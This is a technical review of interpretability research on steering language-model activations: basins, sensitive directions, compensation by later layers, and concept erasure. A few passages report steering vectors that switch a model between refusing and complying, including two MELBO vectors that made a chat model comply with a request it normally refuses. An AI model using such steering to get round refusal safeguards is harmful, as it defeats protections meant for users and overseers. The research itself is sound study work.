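As synthetic activations passed through more layers, their norm growth approached that of natural ones. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as the model routing them into more natural regions. That may be right, but two very different vectors can have the same norm growth. Some convergence should happen even without any correction. If a layer triples a random vector's length, most of the result is what the layer added, so the next layer receives something closer to its usual input.

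The barriers between activations are more informative. When the circle passed through two natural activations and then through several layers, speed was low near each activation and high between them. Pairs of synthetic activations usually shared one basin. On 128 new pairs, the height of the barrier distinguished natural from synthetic pairs well:

| Model | Natural against shuffled pairs | Natural against Gaussian pairs |
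|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.986 | 0.938 |
| Llama | 0.980 | 0.963 |
| OLMo | 0.996 | 0.984 |

The values are again ROC-AUCs. The Gaussian activations match the natural ones in mean and covariance, so the barriers must depend on finer structure that the model learned in training. Neither the speed near a single activation nor the speed profile of a single layer separated natural from Gaussian activations. Like plateaus, the barriers take several layers to form.

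It is less clear whether these basins attract activations in the strict sense. An attractor draws nearby points toward it, so the distances between those points must shrink. Low speed shows only that distances grow less than they do elsewhere on the circle. If a small change doubles inside a basin and grows tenfold at the barrier, the profile dips in the basin even though the activations there have not converged. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* reported that extremely small differences between runs can grow from layer to layer.

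### Refusal and language basins

If basins separate activations that lead to different behavior, steering might work by moving an activation from one basin to another. Finlayson and colleagues started with refusal in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They computed a refusal direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Then they mapped how much the later layers stretch the space around each token of a response.

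In the answer to "Why is the sky blue?", the activations lay in a basin on the compliant side, and many of the maps showed a second, shallower basin in the refusal direction. In the refusal of "How do I poison someone?", the positions were reversed. Moving the activations at the first token of the harmless answer into the refusal basin made the model refuse, and the activations at later tokens then mostly lay on the refusal side too, without being steered.

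This illustrates the basins vividly but doesn't isolate their effect. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so a response that begins with a refusal will usually continue as one. Finlayson and colleagues also pushed the single token harder than researchers usually push each token when they steer all of them. To show that the boundary matters, researchers would have to compare, over many requests, pushes that stop just before it with pushes that go just past it.

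To study languages, they averaged Llama 3.1 8B's layer-16 activations on English, Chinese and Greek Wikipedia and used the differences between the averages as steering vectors. In maps spanned by the English-to-Chinese and English-to-Greek directions, each language's activations fell into a separate basin. The English basin was the largest, which may reflect how much of the training text was in English.

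The basins also matched the model's output. As the researchers moved an activation along the English-to-Chinese direction, the model's most likely next token changed from English to Chinese roughly where the activation passed from one basin into the other. They had removed all earlier context except the start-of-text token, so it is uncertain how closely the basins and the output would match in ordinary use.

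### Choosing the steering strength

If steering succeeds by reaching the right basin, a fixed strength should sometimes fall short and sometimes overshoot. Finlayson and colleagues therefore chose a separate strength for each activation:

1. Move the activation around the circle in the English-to-Chinese direction and measure the speed.
2. Find the basin that contains the unsteered activation.
3. Steer to the point of lowest speed in another basin on the Chinese side, up to a maximum strength.
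4. If the only other basin is in the opposite direction, don't steer, because the output is often already Chinese.
5. If there is no other basin, use a fixed strength. This happened in less than 0.5% of cases.

They compared this adaptive method with three others. The untuned method added the plain difference between the language averages. The tuned method used the single strength that worked best on 1,000 activations from English Wikipedia. The oracle tried many strengths on each test activation and kept the best, which gives an upper bound for steering along this direction. The table shows how often the most likely next token was Chinese, on 10,000 tokens from Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web pages:

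| Method | Wikipedia | Other web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 59.2% | 58.6% |
| Tuned | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| Adaptive | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Oracle | 79.1% | 82.4% |

Even the oracle fails on about a fifth of tokens. Some are language-neutral, such as punctuation, and others complete a word already begun in the text, so no strength can turn them into Chinese.

Most of the improvement comes from tuning one number. On other web pages, tuning adds 16.2 percentage points and the adaptive method adds another 3.1, closing about 40% of the remaining gap to the oracle. On Wikipedia, the adaptive method adds only 1.0 point, closing about 9% of the gap. It also reduced the share of clearly non-Chinese tokens, from 8.2% to 6.6% on other web pages and from 11.2% to 10.6% on Wikipedia. All these differences were statistically significant.

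Finlayson and colleagues tuned the fixed strength on Wikipedia, and the best fixed strength for other web pages may be different. The larger gain on those pages, which they see as a sign that steering by basins generalises better, may therefore come partly from a fixed strength that doesn't suit them. Retuning it on those pages would show how much of the 3.1-point gain comes from the basins.

Finlayson and colleagues also conclude that the experiment shows basins play an active role in the model's computation. The results support the weaker conclusion that a basin's position helps to predict how strongly to steer a given activation. Any rule that adjusts the strength for each activation might beat a fixed strength. Suppose Chinese activations average 10 along the steering direction, and two English ones start at 0 and 4. A fixed strength of 8 moves them to 8 and 12, while a rule that moves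 both to 10 needs no information about basins. Finlayson and colleagues did not compare their method with such a rule.

It is also hard to call basins a cause, because a basin describes how later layers respond to an activation, and those same layers produce the next token. We would therefore expect their response to help predict the output. Steering intervenes on the activation, so it does show that moving the activation changes the language. But to show that the barrier matters, researchers would have to change the barrier while keeping the starting activation and the steering vector fixed. For example, they could weaken the MLP responses that create the barrier and check whether the steering strength needed to switch languages changes as predicted.

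## Why some directions escape damping

An activation can move farther in some directions than in others before later layers react. A direction is more sensitive if a smaller move triggers a reaction. The theory of error correction in superposition predicts that the direction of a single feature is more sensitive than a direction spread over thousands of features.

### Real activations as targets

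Heimersheim and Mendel made an early comparison of this kind in GPT-2 Small. They had no list of the model's features, so they used the difference between the activations of two unrelated texts. That difference should contain a couple of hundred features, about half of them with a negative sign, while a random direction involves far more. They pushed an activation toward another text's activation and, separately, toward a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations. The next-token probabilities jumped after a shorter push toward the real activation than toward the random vector.

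One commenter objected that this doesn't require superposition, because a model that works properly and represents concepts as directions should react when one text's activation starts to look like another's. Heimersheim accepted that superposition might not be the reason, but thought some kind of error correction was still needed to explain the results.

*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) then found a flaw in the comparison. Pushing an activation x toward a target t means adding a multiple of t − x, which subtracts some of x as well as adding some of t. Suppose x and t both have length 10 and are at right angles. A push of length 5 toward t reduces the component along x from 10 to about 6.5. Some of the push's effect may come from removing part of x.

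To avoid subtracting the original activation, Lee and Heimersheim used the difference between two other activations, which they call a mixture. They tested about 2 million tokens at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small. Directions that subtracted the original activation changed the output more than mixtures did, whether they pointed toward a real activation or a random one. Mixtures of real activations had almost the same effect as mixtures of random vectors with matching covariance, so most of the apparent advantage of real activations was gone. Both kinds of mixture had more effect than completely random directions, which suggests that a model is more sensitive in directions where its activations normally vary. Heimersheim later added a note to the original post expressing less confidence in its result.

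The flaw may not explain all of the initial difference. Both kinds of target in the first experiment subtracted the original activation, so subtraction alone doesn't explain why the real ones had a larger effect. Heimersheim and Mendel also saw the difference when they rotated activations at constant length, and a rotation through a given angle reduces the original activation's contribution by the same amount in every direction. Lee and Heimersheim tested only straight pushes.

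They also pushed activations along single SAE latents that were inactive in the text. Every set of latents had more effect than completely random directions, but only some had more effect than the mixtures. Latents had more effect if they came from an SAE that uses fewer latents per activation. Training an SAE to preserve the model's output as well as reconstruct its activations didn't produce latents with stronger effects.

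### Activations built from SAE latents

If SAE latents are the model's features, combining them should produce vectors that behave like real activations. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues tested this in an early layer in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024). They pushed each of 1,000 real activations toward a target in 100 steps and recorded the step at which the final layer's activation changed fastest.

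They built one kind of target by replacing each active latent with another that is active about as often. For a second kind, they also copied the angles between the strongest latent and the others. The table gives the average step of fastest change, first with steps of fixed length and then with steps scaled so that the hundredth reaches the target:

| Target | Fixed steps | Scaled steps |
|---|---|---|
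| Another real activation | 41 | 52 |
| Random vector, same mean and covariance | 52 | 65 |
| Latents matched for frequency | 50 | 57 |
| Latents matched for frequency and angle | 43 | 56 |

When the steps are adjusted for distance, copying the angles makes a difference of only about one step, and both kinds of synthetic target still fall between the real and random ones. With fixed steps, copying the angles seems to make the synthetic targets nearly as good as real ones, but these targets were also closer to the starting activations. These directions are all computed by subtracting the original activation, so they share the flaw that Lee and Heimersheim identified.

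Giglemiani and colleagues also pushed the synthetic activations toward random vectors. Real activations had clear plateaus, but synthetic ones matched for frequency and angle had plateaus about as weak as those of random vectors, and synthetic ones matched only for frequency had even weaker plateaus. The SAE's reconstruction error explained little of this difference. Combining latents therefore approximates where real activations lie fairly well, but doesn't reproduce what makes them stable.

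### Comparing directions with their mixtures

In *Finding features in Transformers*, an earlier update on the same line of work, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated activations in three models along three contrastive directions: English to Mandarin, Python to Haskell, and male to female. Later layers reacted to much smaller rotations along these directions than along SAE latents, which mostly behaved like random directions. The random directions were differences between real activations, so activations vary along them too, and that variation alone doesn't explain why later layers were more sensitive to the contrastive directions.

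A sensitive direction still need not be a feature. It could contain a feature along with much else, or combine several. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore asked whether later layers react more readily to a candidate direction than to a mixture of two candidates. They call the pattern that the theory predicts feature-specific error correction. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Take the residual stream a at the last token of a five-token web text, after an early layer (layer 2 by default).
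2. Rotate it by an angle α toward a perpendicular direction d, keeping its length |a| constant. This adds |a| sin α along d.
3. Let the later layers recompute, and measure how far the stream at the second-to-last layer has moved.
4. Take the median over 30 texts and find the smallest angle at which the movement passes a threshold. This is the plateau-breaking angle.
5. Repeat for mixtures of two directions, d = d₁ cos φ + d₂ sin φ, where φ runs from 0° (only d₁) to 90° (only d₂).

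The threshold is half the smaller of the maximum responses along d₁ alone and d₂ alone. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first tried a single threshold for all pairs, but some directions never reached it and others passed it almost immediately.

They assume that the response depends on a sum in which each feature direction f has a weight w:

w₁ |f₁ · v|^p + w₂ |f₂ · v|^p + …

Here v is the change to the stream. If d₁ and d₂ are two of these directions and the others contribute little, the plateau-breaking angle α of a mixture satisfies

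(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

where α₁ and α₂ are the plateau-breaking angles of the two pure directions. This is the equation of a superellipse. At p = 2, it gives a circle once each axis is scaled by its own plateau-breaking angle, so mixtures are no harder to push along than pure directions. As p grows, the curve bulges toward a square, and mixtures need a larger push.

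In Gemma-2-9B, a direction for wealth and one for gender gave p = 2.40, and the measured points were on average 1.2% from the fitted curve. Steering along a mixture of the two made the model continue a neutral sentence by describing a homeless woman with no money, so the mixture also had a recognisable meaning.

### What the exponent means

Suppose both pure directions break the plateau after a push of the same size, s₀, measured as |a| sin α. For an even mixture, φ is 45° and the equation becomes

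2 × (s / (√2 s₀))^p = 1, so s = 2^(1/2 − 1/p) × s₀

At p = 2, the mixture needs the same push as either pure direction. At p = 2.4, it needs about 6% more (a factor of 2^(1/12)). If later layers responded only when one of the two components passed its own threshold, p would be infinite and the mixture would need 41% more.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted p for pairs of six types of direction in Gemma-2-9B. The last column follows from the formula above:

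| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% interval | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 6.2% |
| Most active SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 3.3% |
| Differences between random texts | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 0.5% |

MELBO directions come from a search for vectors with large effects on later layers. Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most, so their low exponent shows that high variance doesn't produce a high exponent. The differences between random texts are the strictest control, because the researchers built them the same way as contrastive directions, except that the paired texts share no concept. The evidence is weakest for MELBO, whose interval almost reaches 2 and overlaps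 those of all the controls.

The contrastive result covers 318 pairs drawn from 33 directions for concepts, human languages and programming languages. It also held in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. Across these models and different layers, thresholds and measures, the mean stayed between 2.24 and 2.63.

A single direction's 6% advantage over a mixture of two is small, but it would grow with the number of directions mixed if the same formula held. An even mixture of n equally sensitive directions would need n^(1/2 − 1/p) times the push that a single direction needs, or 47% more for 100 directions at p = 2.4. This is an extrapolation, since Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the formula only to pairs.

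The exponent also says nothing about overall sensitivity. Each axis is scaled by its own plateau-breaking angle, so two directions that barely affect the model could have a high p. SAE latents illustrate the difference. In the earlier update they were mostly no more sensitive than random directions, yet they have a mean p of 2.28. (The two experiments selected their latents differently, which may account for part of the contrast.)

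When p is above 2, a pure direction is more sensitive than mixtures close to it, but not necessarily more sensitive than every mixture. Suppose one direction breaks the plateau after a push of 10 and a second, weaker direction after a push of 12. At p = 2.4, an even mixture needs a push of about 11.5, so it is more sensitive than the weaker direction alone. Adding only a little of the stronger direction to the weaker one, however, makes it less sensitive. At p = 2, adding any amount of the stronger direction makes the weaker one more sensitive, and an even mixture needs a push of about 10.9.

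### Why an exponent of 2 isn't enough

When p is 2, the sum of squared components can be written with a single matrix A:

w₁ (f₁ · v)² + w₂ (f₂ · v)² + … = vᵀ A v

If the stream has d entries, A is a d × d matrix, so it has at most d perpendicular directions with their own levels of sensitivity. These directions and levels determine the response in every other direction. A network in superposition has more than d features, so it can't give each one its own level.

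In a two-dimensional example, three equally weighted features lie at 0°, 60° and 120°. For a push of length 1 along the first feature, the squared projections onto the three features sum to 1² + 0.5² + 0.5² = 1.5. A push of the same length at 30°, halfway between two features, gives 0.75 + 0.75 + 0 = 1.5. Every other angle also gives 1.5, so later layers can't use this sum to distinguish a feature from a direction between features.

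A higher exponent can break this tie but doesn't always favor the features. With p = 6, the same two pushes give 1.03 for the feature and 0.84 for the direction between features. With p = 3, they give 1.25 and 1.30, so the direction between features has the slightly higher value. The overlaps in this example are much larger than theorists expect in a real model, where thousands of dimensions leave room for features to be nearly perpendicular. A p above 2 is therefore necessary for this type of error correction but doesn't prove that it is happening.

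### Rotating away from the features

If p reflects alignment with features, it should fall as the tested directions turn away from those features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the directions from 40 of the contrastive pairs step by step toward random directions. The median p fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0.

The features of a language model are unknown, so the researchers repeated the test in a small artificial network whose features are known. The network has 1,024 neurons and removes noise from inputs with two active features out of 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384. Along the true features, p was between 3 and 3.4, and it was highest with the most features per neuron. It fell toward 2 as the directions turned away from the true features, and was 2.3 to 2.6 at a cosine of about 0.8.

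Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim infer that contrastive directions may be imperfect copies of features whose true exponent is higher. Their measurements are consistent with this, but also with a language model whose features have an exponent of only 2.4. The artificial network also has random connections, and the researchers tuned only two overall scaling factors instead of training every weight.

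In one example from this network, pushes along two features broke the plateau at sizes of about 4.1 and 4.3. An even mixture of the two broke it at 4.7, and random directions broke it at 5.9. So the gap between features and random directions can be several times larger than the gap that p measures.

### Searching for sensitive directions

MELBO looks for sensitive directions without any examples of a concept. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, add a vector θ to an early layer and adjust it by gradient ascent to change a later layer as much as possible. In a simple version, the goal is to maximise

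Σ |Z_t(θ) − Z_t(0)|² subject to |θ| = R

where Z_t(θ) is the later layer's activation at token t with the vector added, and Z_t(0) is the activation without it. The length R has to be fixed, because otherwise the search could increase the effect just by making the vector longer.

For most of the prompts they tried, Mack and Turner found an intermediate vector length R at which the model wrote fluent text that differed in substance from its usual answer. With random vectors of the same length, the model mostly reworded its usual answer or left it unchanged. Mack reports from experience, not a systematic test, that random vectors did not work well at any length. The proposed explanation is that deep networks are stable against noise, so a vector with a large effect at this length must lie partly along directions that the network uses.

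This is reasonable evidence that the vectors contain something important, but it doesn't show that any one of them is a feature. A search for vectors with a large downstream effect will find them whatever causes the effect. Such a vector can combine several features, or push the residual stream into a state that no text produces and that later layers handle badly. Most of the vectors also did nothing of interest. When Mack and Turner trained 32 of them on a request that Qwen-14B-Chat normally refuses, most only reworded the refusal.

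Two of the 32 vectors each made the model comply. Mack and Turner required all the vectors to be at right angles to each other, so these two can't both be the direction for compliance. Each might contain part of a shared feature, or they might produce the same behavior through separate mechanisms.

The exponent p for MELBO directions supports the same conclusion. These directions have the lowest mean p of the three candidate types, although they are the only ones that researchers selected for their effect on later layers.

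Searching for directions with a high exponent p doesn't reliably find features. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found high-p directions that didn't otherwise behave like features. They conclude that a p above 2 is necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

*In search of natural features* (2026) reports a similar outcome for a different score, which measures how much more an MLP amplifies strong signals along a direction than weak ones. In a GPT-2 Small without LayerNorm, SAE latents scored higher than typical activations. But maximizing the score, starting from over 100,000 tokens, led to just four directions, associated with the word "the", white space, word continuations and abstract nouns. A model presumably uses far more than four features, so the highest-scoring directions aren't a complete list of them.

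The exponent p may also have failed to detect real features in one case. Ferreira da Silva applied the test to J-lens, an Anthropic method that assigns a direction to each token, using 100 pairs of Chinese tokens in Qwen3.6-27B. The exponent provided no evidence that these directions are privileged, although it did for contrastive directions. J-lens seems to work well in other respects, so Ferreira da Silva now has less confidence in both J-lens and the test.

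### Candidate explanations

The explanation with the most direct support is that some directions escape damping because they align with features. Candidate features have higher exponents than the controls, and the exponent falls when researchers rotate the direction away from them. But these are only candidates, and the only test with known features used an artificial network. The effect also varies between texts. For the wealth and gender directions, the researchers report that the response exceeded the random baseline on at least 63% of the texts at every angle, so as many as 37% could be exceptions at a given angle.

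A direction might instead escape because few later components oppose it. The weights partly predict how strongly a unit reacts to a signal, but not whether it opposes or supports it. Ahmad and colleagues also didn't compare steering vectors that fade with ones that last. The directions that neighboring layers reverse or promote suggest the same explanation, which is also untested for steering. One could test it by adding up the predicted opposition to each of many vectors of equal length and checking whether those with the least predicted opposition fade least.

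The remaining possible explanation is that some directions reach another basin sooner. Finlayson and colleagues expect successful steering to move an activation into another basin. A contrastive direction from English to Mandarin points toward a region full of real activations, while a random direction probably does not.

Some evidence fits this account. Ferreira da Silva reports that steering Qwen3 from English to Mandarin worked best at about 20°, where around 80% of output tokens were Mandarin. The later layers' response peaked near the same angle, and the output began to change at about the angle where that response began. But the match shows only that the output changes when later activations do. Finlayson and colleagues used basins to choose how far to steer along one direction, but didn't test whether sensitive directions have closer boundaries than insensitive ones.

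The exponent can't distinguish the feature account from the basin account, because a basin with flat walls would also raise it. If one wall is perpendicular to d₁ and another to d₂, an even mixture of the two directions approaches both walls at an angle and must travel 41% further to reach either. Slightly rounded walls would make the extra distance smaller, as in the measurements. A better test would keep the direction fixed and vary the starting activation. If the basin account is right, the plateau-breaking angle should depend on the distance to the nearest boundary, even when the direction's alignment with features stays the same.

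All these experiments measure how far later activations move, not how much of the added vector is left, so a vector could leave the plateau at a low strength and still fade along its own direction. To connect sensitivity with attenuation, researchers would have to measure both for the same vectors, at the same strength and in the same model.

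## What compensation does to steering

Steering aims to change a model's output, and the size of that change can differ a lot from how much of the steering vector survives in the residual stream. Later layers can shrink the vector after passing its effect on, or leave it in place and cancel its effect on the output. Measuring how much compensation weakens steering requires comparing the actual change in the output with the change that would have occurred if later layers had not reacted to the vector.

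### Measuring the steering loss

Three runs on the same text would give that comparison:

1. Run the model without steering. Save the output of every attention part and MLP after the steering layer, and record the margin between two tokens of interest, M₀.
2. Add the vector, but replace every later output with its saved value. Record the margin, M(frozen).
3. Add the vector and let the later layers react. Record the margin, M(free).

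The ratio of the two effects is

ratio = (M(free) − M₀) / (M(frozen) − M₀)

and the steering loss is one minus this ratio. Suppose the margin for refusing over complying is −1.0 without steering and 1.0 with the vector added and later outputs frozen. The frozen effect is then 2.0, and the free run could turn out in several ways:

| Margin with later layers free | Effect | Ratio | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
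| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | Later layers remove 40% of the effect |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 1 | No net reaction |
| 4.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | Later layers amplify the effect |
| −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Later layers reverse the effect |

The experimenter also has to decide whether to freeze the final normalisation's divisor in the second run. Dilution counts as part of the loss only if the divisor is frozen.

Compensation can be large even when the ratio is above one. If some later layers add 3.0 to a frozen effect of 2.0 and others subtract 1.5, the free effect is 3.5 and the ratio is 1.75. Freezing only the opposing layers would give an effect of 5.0, so those layers reduce the steering effect by 30%.

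The ratio is also unstable when the frozen effect is small. With every later output frozen, a vector can change the logits only through the unembedding matrix, but many vectors work mainly by changing what later layers compute. Adding a vector after the last layer is equivalent to adding it earlier and freezing every later output. When Shih and colleagues added vectors after the last layer, the effects were −0.03 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.06 in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.54 and 0.82 for early addition, on a scale where 1 is the gain from copying in the activations of a correct prompt. The ratio would be about −17 in Qwen and 14 in Llama, but neither value is informative because both frozen effects are indistinguishable from zero. Shih and colleagues call the test inconclusive because a numerical check on another of its conditions failed.

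No published study appears to report the steering-loss ratio itself. The closest is by Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, who steered refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They added a refusal vector to make the models refuse harmless requests and subtracted it to make them comply with harmful ones. Then they repeated the steering with one part of the reaction blocked at every layer and measured how far the share of successful answers fell:

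| What they blocked | Average loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Changes in attention scores, which set where heads attend | 8.8 |
| Changes in attention values, which set what heads gather | 64.0 |
| The vector's direct input to the attention values | 47.0 |
| The vector's direct input to the MLPs | 45.2 |

Blocking later layers' reactions to the steering vector made steering weaker in all three models and for both kinds of request, so later layers carried most of the effect. If these reactions had mostly opposed the vector, blocking them would have made steering stronger. In a separate test on logits, about 10% of the connections between components recovered 85% of the effect with the rest held at their unsteered values, so the other connections added a little more on balance.

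At least one component, attention head 17.6 in Gemma 2 2B, did reduce the steering effect. Its output in response to the vector pointed away from tokens about harm. Cheng and colleagues suggest that representing a concept well in some heads forces other heads to represent its opposite.

These results come from a behavior that the researchers chose because it is easy to steer, at the layer where steering worked best. They provide little evidence about vectors that fail, and compensation might explain those failures.

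### Weakening and distortion

When compensation only weakens steering, it is mostly a nuisance. For example, if later layers removed 40% of every vector's effect at every strength, the experimenter could restore the full effect by multiplying the strength by 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Compensation does more harm when it distorts steering in ways that a larger vector can't fix.

A threshold in strength is one such distortion. It could arise because later layers can correct only a limited amount of change, or because an activation has to leave a basin. But a small effect at low strength isn't by itself evidence of a threshold. When Shih and colleagues shrank their vectors to the size of a natural change in activation, the effects fell to 0.007 in Qwen and 0.017 in Llama. The vectors were 77 times shorter in Qwen and 26 times shorter in Llama, so a proportional response would have given 0.007 and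 0.032. The Qwen result matches this prediction, and the Llama result is within the margin of error. Detecting a threshold would require measurements at strengths in between.

The strength needed may also be high enough to degrade the model's output. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), steering at standard strengths failed on about a quarter of prompts. A strength of 8 almost always shifted their logits, but often left the text incoherent or off-topic. Such prompts may have no useful steering strength, whether because of compensation or because the vector doesn't suit them.

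Counterweights could add side effects to steering. Suppose a unit opposes a signal by writing −0.5 along it, and the same output adds 0.4 along an unrelated direction, such as formality. If steering doubles the signal and the unit responds in proportion, it writes −1.0 along the signal and 0.8 toward formality. Steering then produces less of the intended change and also makes the text more formal. Raising the steering strength to recover the loss makes the text more formal still. If the experimenter removes the signal instead, the unit stops writing and the text becomes less formal.

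No one seems to have traced a measured side effect of steering to compensation by later layers. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) traces one to attention, in a method that steers by changing the queries attention heads use to choose tokens. As the steering gets stronger, heads attend less to the tokens that matter for the task, and performance on reasoning benchmarks drops. Blocking the directions responsible kept attention on those tokens while the steering still worked. The steering vector itself causes this loss of focus, rather than a reaction against it, so side effects alone don't show that compensation has taken place.

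Steering can have the opposite of its intended effect. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports adding one fixed vector, built to favor correct answers, to Gemma-3-4B. The vector favored whichever answer the model already leaned toward, whether correct or incorrect. Its average effect could therefore be near zero across questions where the model leaned toward the correct answer and questions where it leaned toward the incorrect one, even though the vector clearly affected both.

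### Twenty-nine configurations without a gain

A null result can have many explanations, as a study of medical questions shows. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, examined cases in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reasons its way to a wrong answer on a question it usually gets right. Liu calls this overthinking and defines it as a wrong answer of more than 200 tokens to a question that the model answers correctly in at least six of ten attempts.

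A simple classifier could partly recognise overthinking from the model's activations, so Liu tried to correct it with 29 steering configurations. Their vectors came from contrasts between right and wrong answers, the classifier's weights and the end of the prompt. Some configurations steered at several layers at once or used several directions. The main test covered 1,273 questions. None of the configurations reliably improved accuracy, and steering with vectors specific to each type of failure changed it by −0.2 percentage points (95% interval −2.8 to 2.4).

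Later layers had not removed the vectors, which affected the model's output without making it more accurate. When Liu compared the full answers in three conditions, steering had changed 38 to 56% of them, and the model had shifted toward one of the multiple-choice options. Some answers may have changed by chance, since generation involved a little randomness, but chance wouldn't produce a consistent shift toward one option.

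Several explanations don't involve compensation:

| Explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The direction also carries information the model needs | Removing it lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions changed it by +0.3 on average |
| The signal is weak | The classifier was right 71.6% of the time, against 66.7% for always choosing the commoner class |
| The problem develops while the model writes | A classifier at the end of the prompt reached only 54.4%, with 50% expected from guessing |
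| One vector doesn't fit every error | Even an ideal shift between the class averages moved only 58% of the overthinking cases closer to the correct class |
| The direction isn't aligned with the output | The unembedding matrix maps it to unrelated tokens |
| The layer or strength was wrong | Liu tried five strengths and up to five layers at once, without a gain |
| The code didn't work | The same code successfully steered refusal |

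Liu favors the first explanation. About 88% of each failure vector lay along a direction shared by all types of failure, and steering along that shared direction lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Almost none of the vector for refusal, which did respond to steering, was shared, but this comparison has only two cases. Liu also accepts that the overthinking direction might be part of correct reasoning, so that any change to it does damage.

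*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) also links steering success to alignment with the output. It scored how well the unembedding matrix could decode each of 24 concepts from the residual stream. Across five models, this score had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. Some concepts were present in the stream but the unembedding matrix could not decode them, and steering them had no effect except at late layers. A vector can therefore fail because later layers never turn it into the right output, even if none of them counteracts it.

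Liu's tests also had low statistical power, each with only about a 20% chance of detecting a real effect. Even if the 29 tests were independent, they would all miss the effect about 0.15% of the time (0.8²⁹), far more often than Liu's estimate of below 10⁻¹⁵ for all 29 coming out near zero if the true gain were at least 2.5 points. The tests were not independent, because they reused the same model and questions. The null result is still convincing evidence against large gains, but it is weaker evidence against small ones.

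Liu got slightly better results from a more flexible edit, using a small non-linear network trained to compute a different change for each activation. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, as 140 wrong answers became right and 104 right answers became wrong. The p-value was 0.025, which is modest evidence after so many attempts. If the gain is real, later layers don't undo every helpful edit.

None of this rules out partial compensation. Later layers might have removed the part of each vector that would have helped and kept the part that did harm. One could test this by steering the model while it reads a fixed reasoning text, then comparing the margin for the right option when later layers are free to respond and when they are frozen.

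### Concepts that return after removal

Removing a concept is also a form of steering, and it can fail because the concept reappears in later layers. The usual method takes a direction u of length 1 and subtracts the stream's component along it:

h ← h − (h · u)u

Suppose layer 5 writes 3 units of a concept along direction u and layer 10 writes 2 more. Removing the concept after layer 6 leaves 0, but by layer 11 the stream contains 2 units again. Layer 10 wrote the same 2 units in the intact model, so it hasn't compensated for the removal. If it wrote 4 units after the removal, the extra 2 would be compensation. A measurement at the end of the model can't distinguish the two cases without a record of how much layer 10 wrote in the intact model.

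Later layers can also rebuild a removed concept from several sources. The removal deletes only the component along u, so the same information may survive in other directions, in a non-linear form, or at other token positions, from which attention can copy it. For example, if the removal deletes the fact that "table" is a noun, a later MLP could recompute it from the word itself.

Elazar and colleagues tested BERT for this recovery in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They trained a linear classifier to recognise a property such as part of speech, removed the directions it used, and repeated this until new classifiers did little better than guessing. Then they let the rest of the model run and trained new classifiers on each later layer.

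When BERT could see the word in question, later layers recovered most of the removed information. Later classifiers were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual after a removal in one of the first seven layers, and 17 to 46 points less accurate after a removal in the second half of the model. When the researchers hid the word, the pattern reversed, and a removal at the second layer left later classifiers at 33 to 42% accuracy. This suggests that later layers could recover from early removals because the word was visible.

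However, the method itself was rather destructive. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated it and found that, in two of three cases, removing random directions hurt performance on the main task more than removing the supposedly relevant ones.

In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues derived the smallest edit that prevents any linear classifier from recovering a concept. The condition is that no entry of the edited activation has any covariance with the concept's label. For part of speech in BERT, their edit removed 17 dimensions, while the older method removed 360. An edit this small can be applied at every layer, which they call concept scrubbing:

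1. Fit an eraser to the activations that the first layer reads.
2. Apply it, and run the layer on the erased activations.
3. Fit the next eraser to the activations that result, and continue to the last layer.

The order matters because each removal changes the activations in every later layer. Erasers fitted separately to the intact model could fail to remove the concept when applied together, since later layers may represent it differently after the earlier removals.

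Scrubbing part-of-speech information greatly increased prediction error. In LLaMA 7B, the error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. In Pythia-6.9B, it rose from 0.64 to 3.57, compared with 0.66 for random subspaces. The scrubbed Pythia model did worse than guessing each token from its overall frequency, without context, which would give an error of 2.66. The model must therefore have lost more than information about parts of speech, or become unable to use what remained.

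More recent work gives mixed support to the idea that removing a concept at several layers prevents it from returning. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, removing the concept at the deepest available site reduced it most in 40 of 42 cases, as expected when fewer layers remain to rebuild it. But for Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL, removing it at all the sites together always worked less well than the best single removal. This might be because the directions no longer fit after the earlier removals, as Belrose and colleagues' reasoning would suggest.

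Looped transformers, which pass the stream through the same layers several times, offer a simpler test. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), removing a single concept direction in the second loop of the model Ouro left all 42 answers unchanged, while removing ten directions left only 6 unchanged. The proposed explanation is that the next loop can rebuild a concept after a narrow removal but not after a wide one. The wide removal also destroys more unrelated information, so the drop can't be attributed to failed rebuilding alone.

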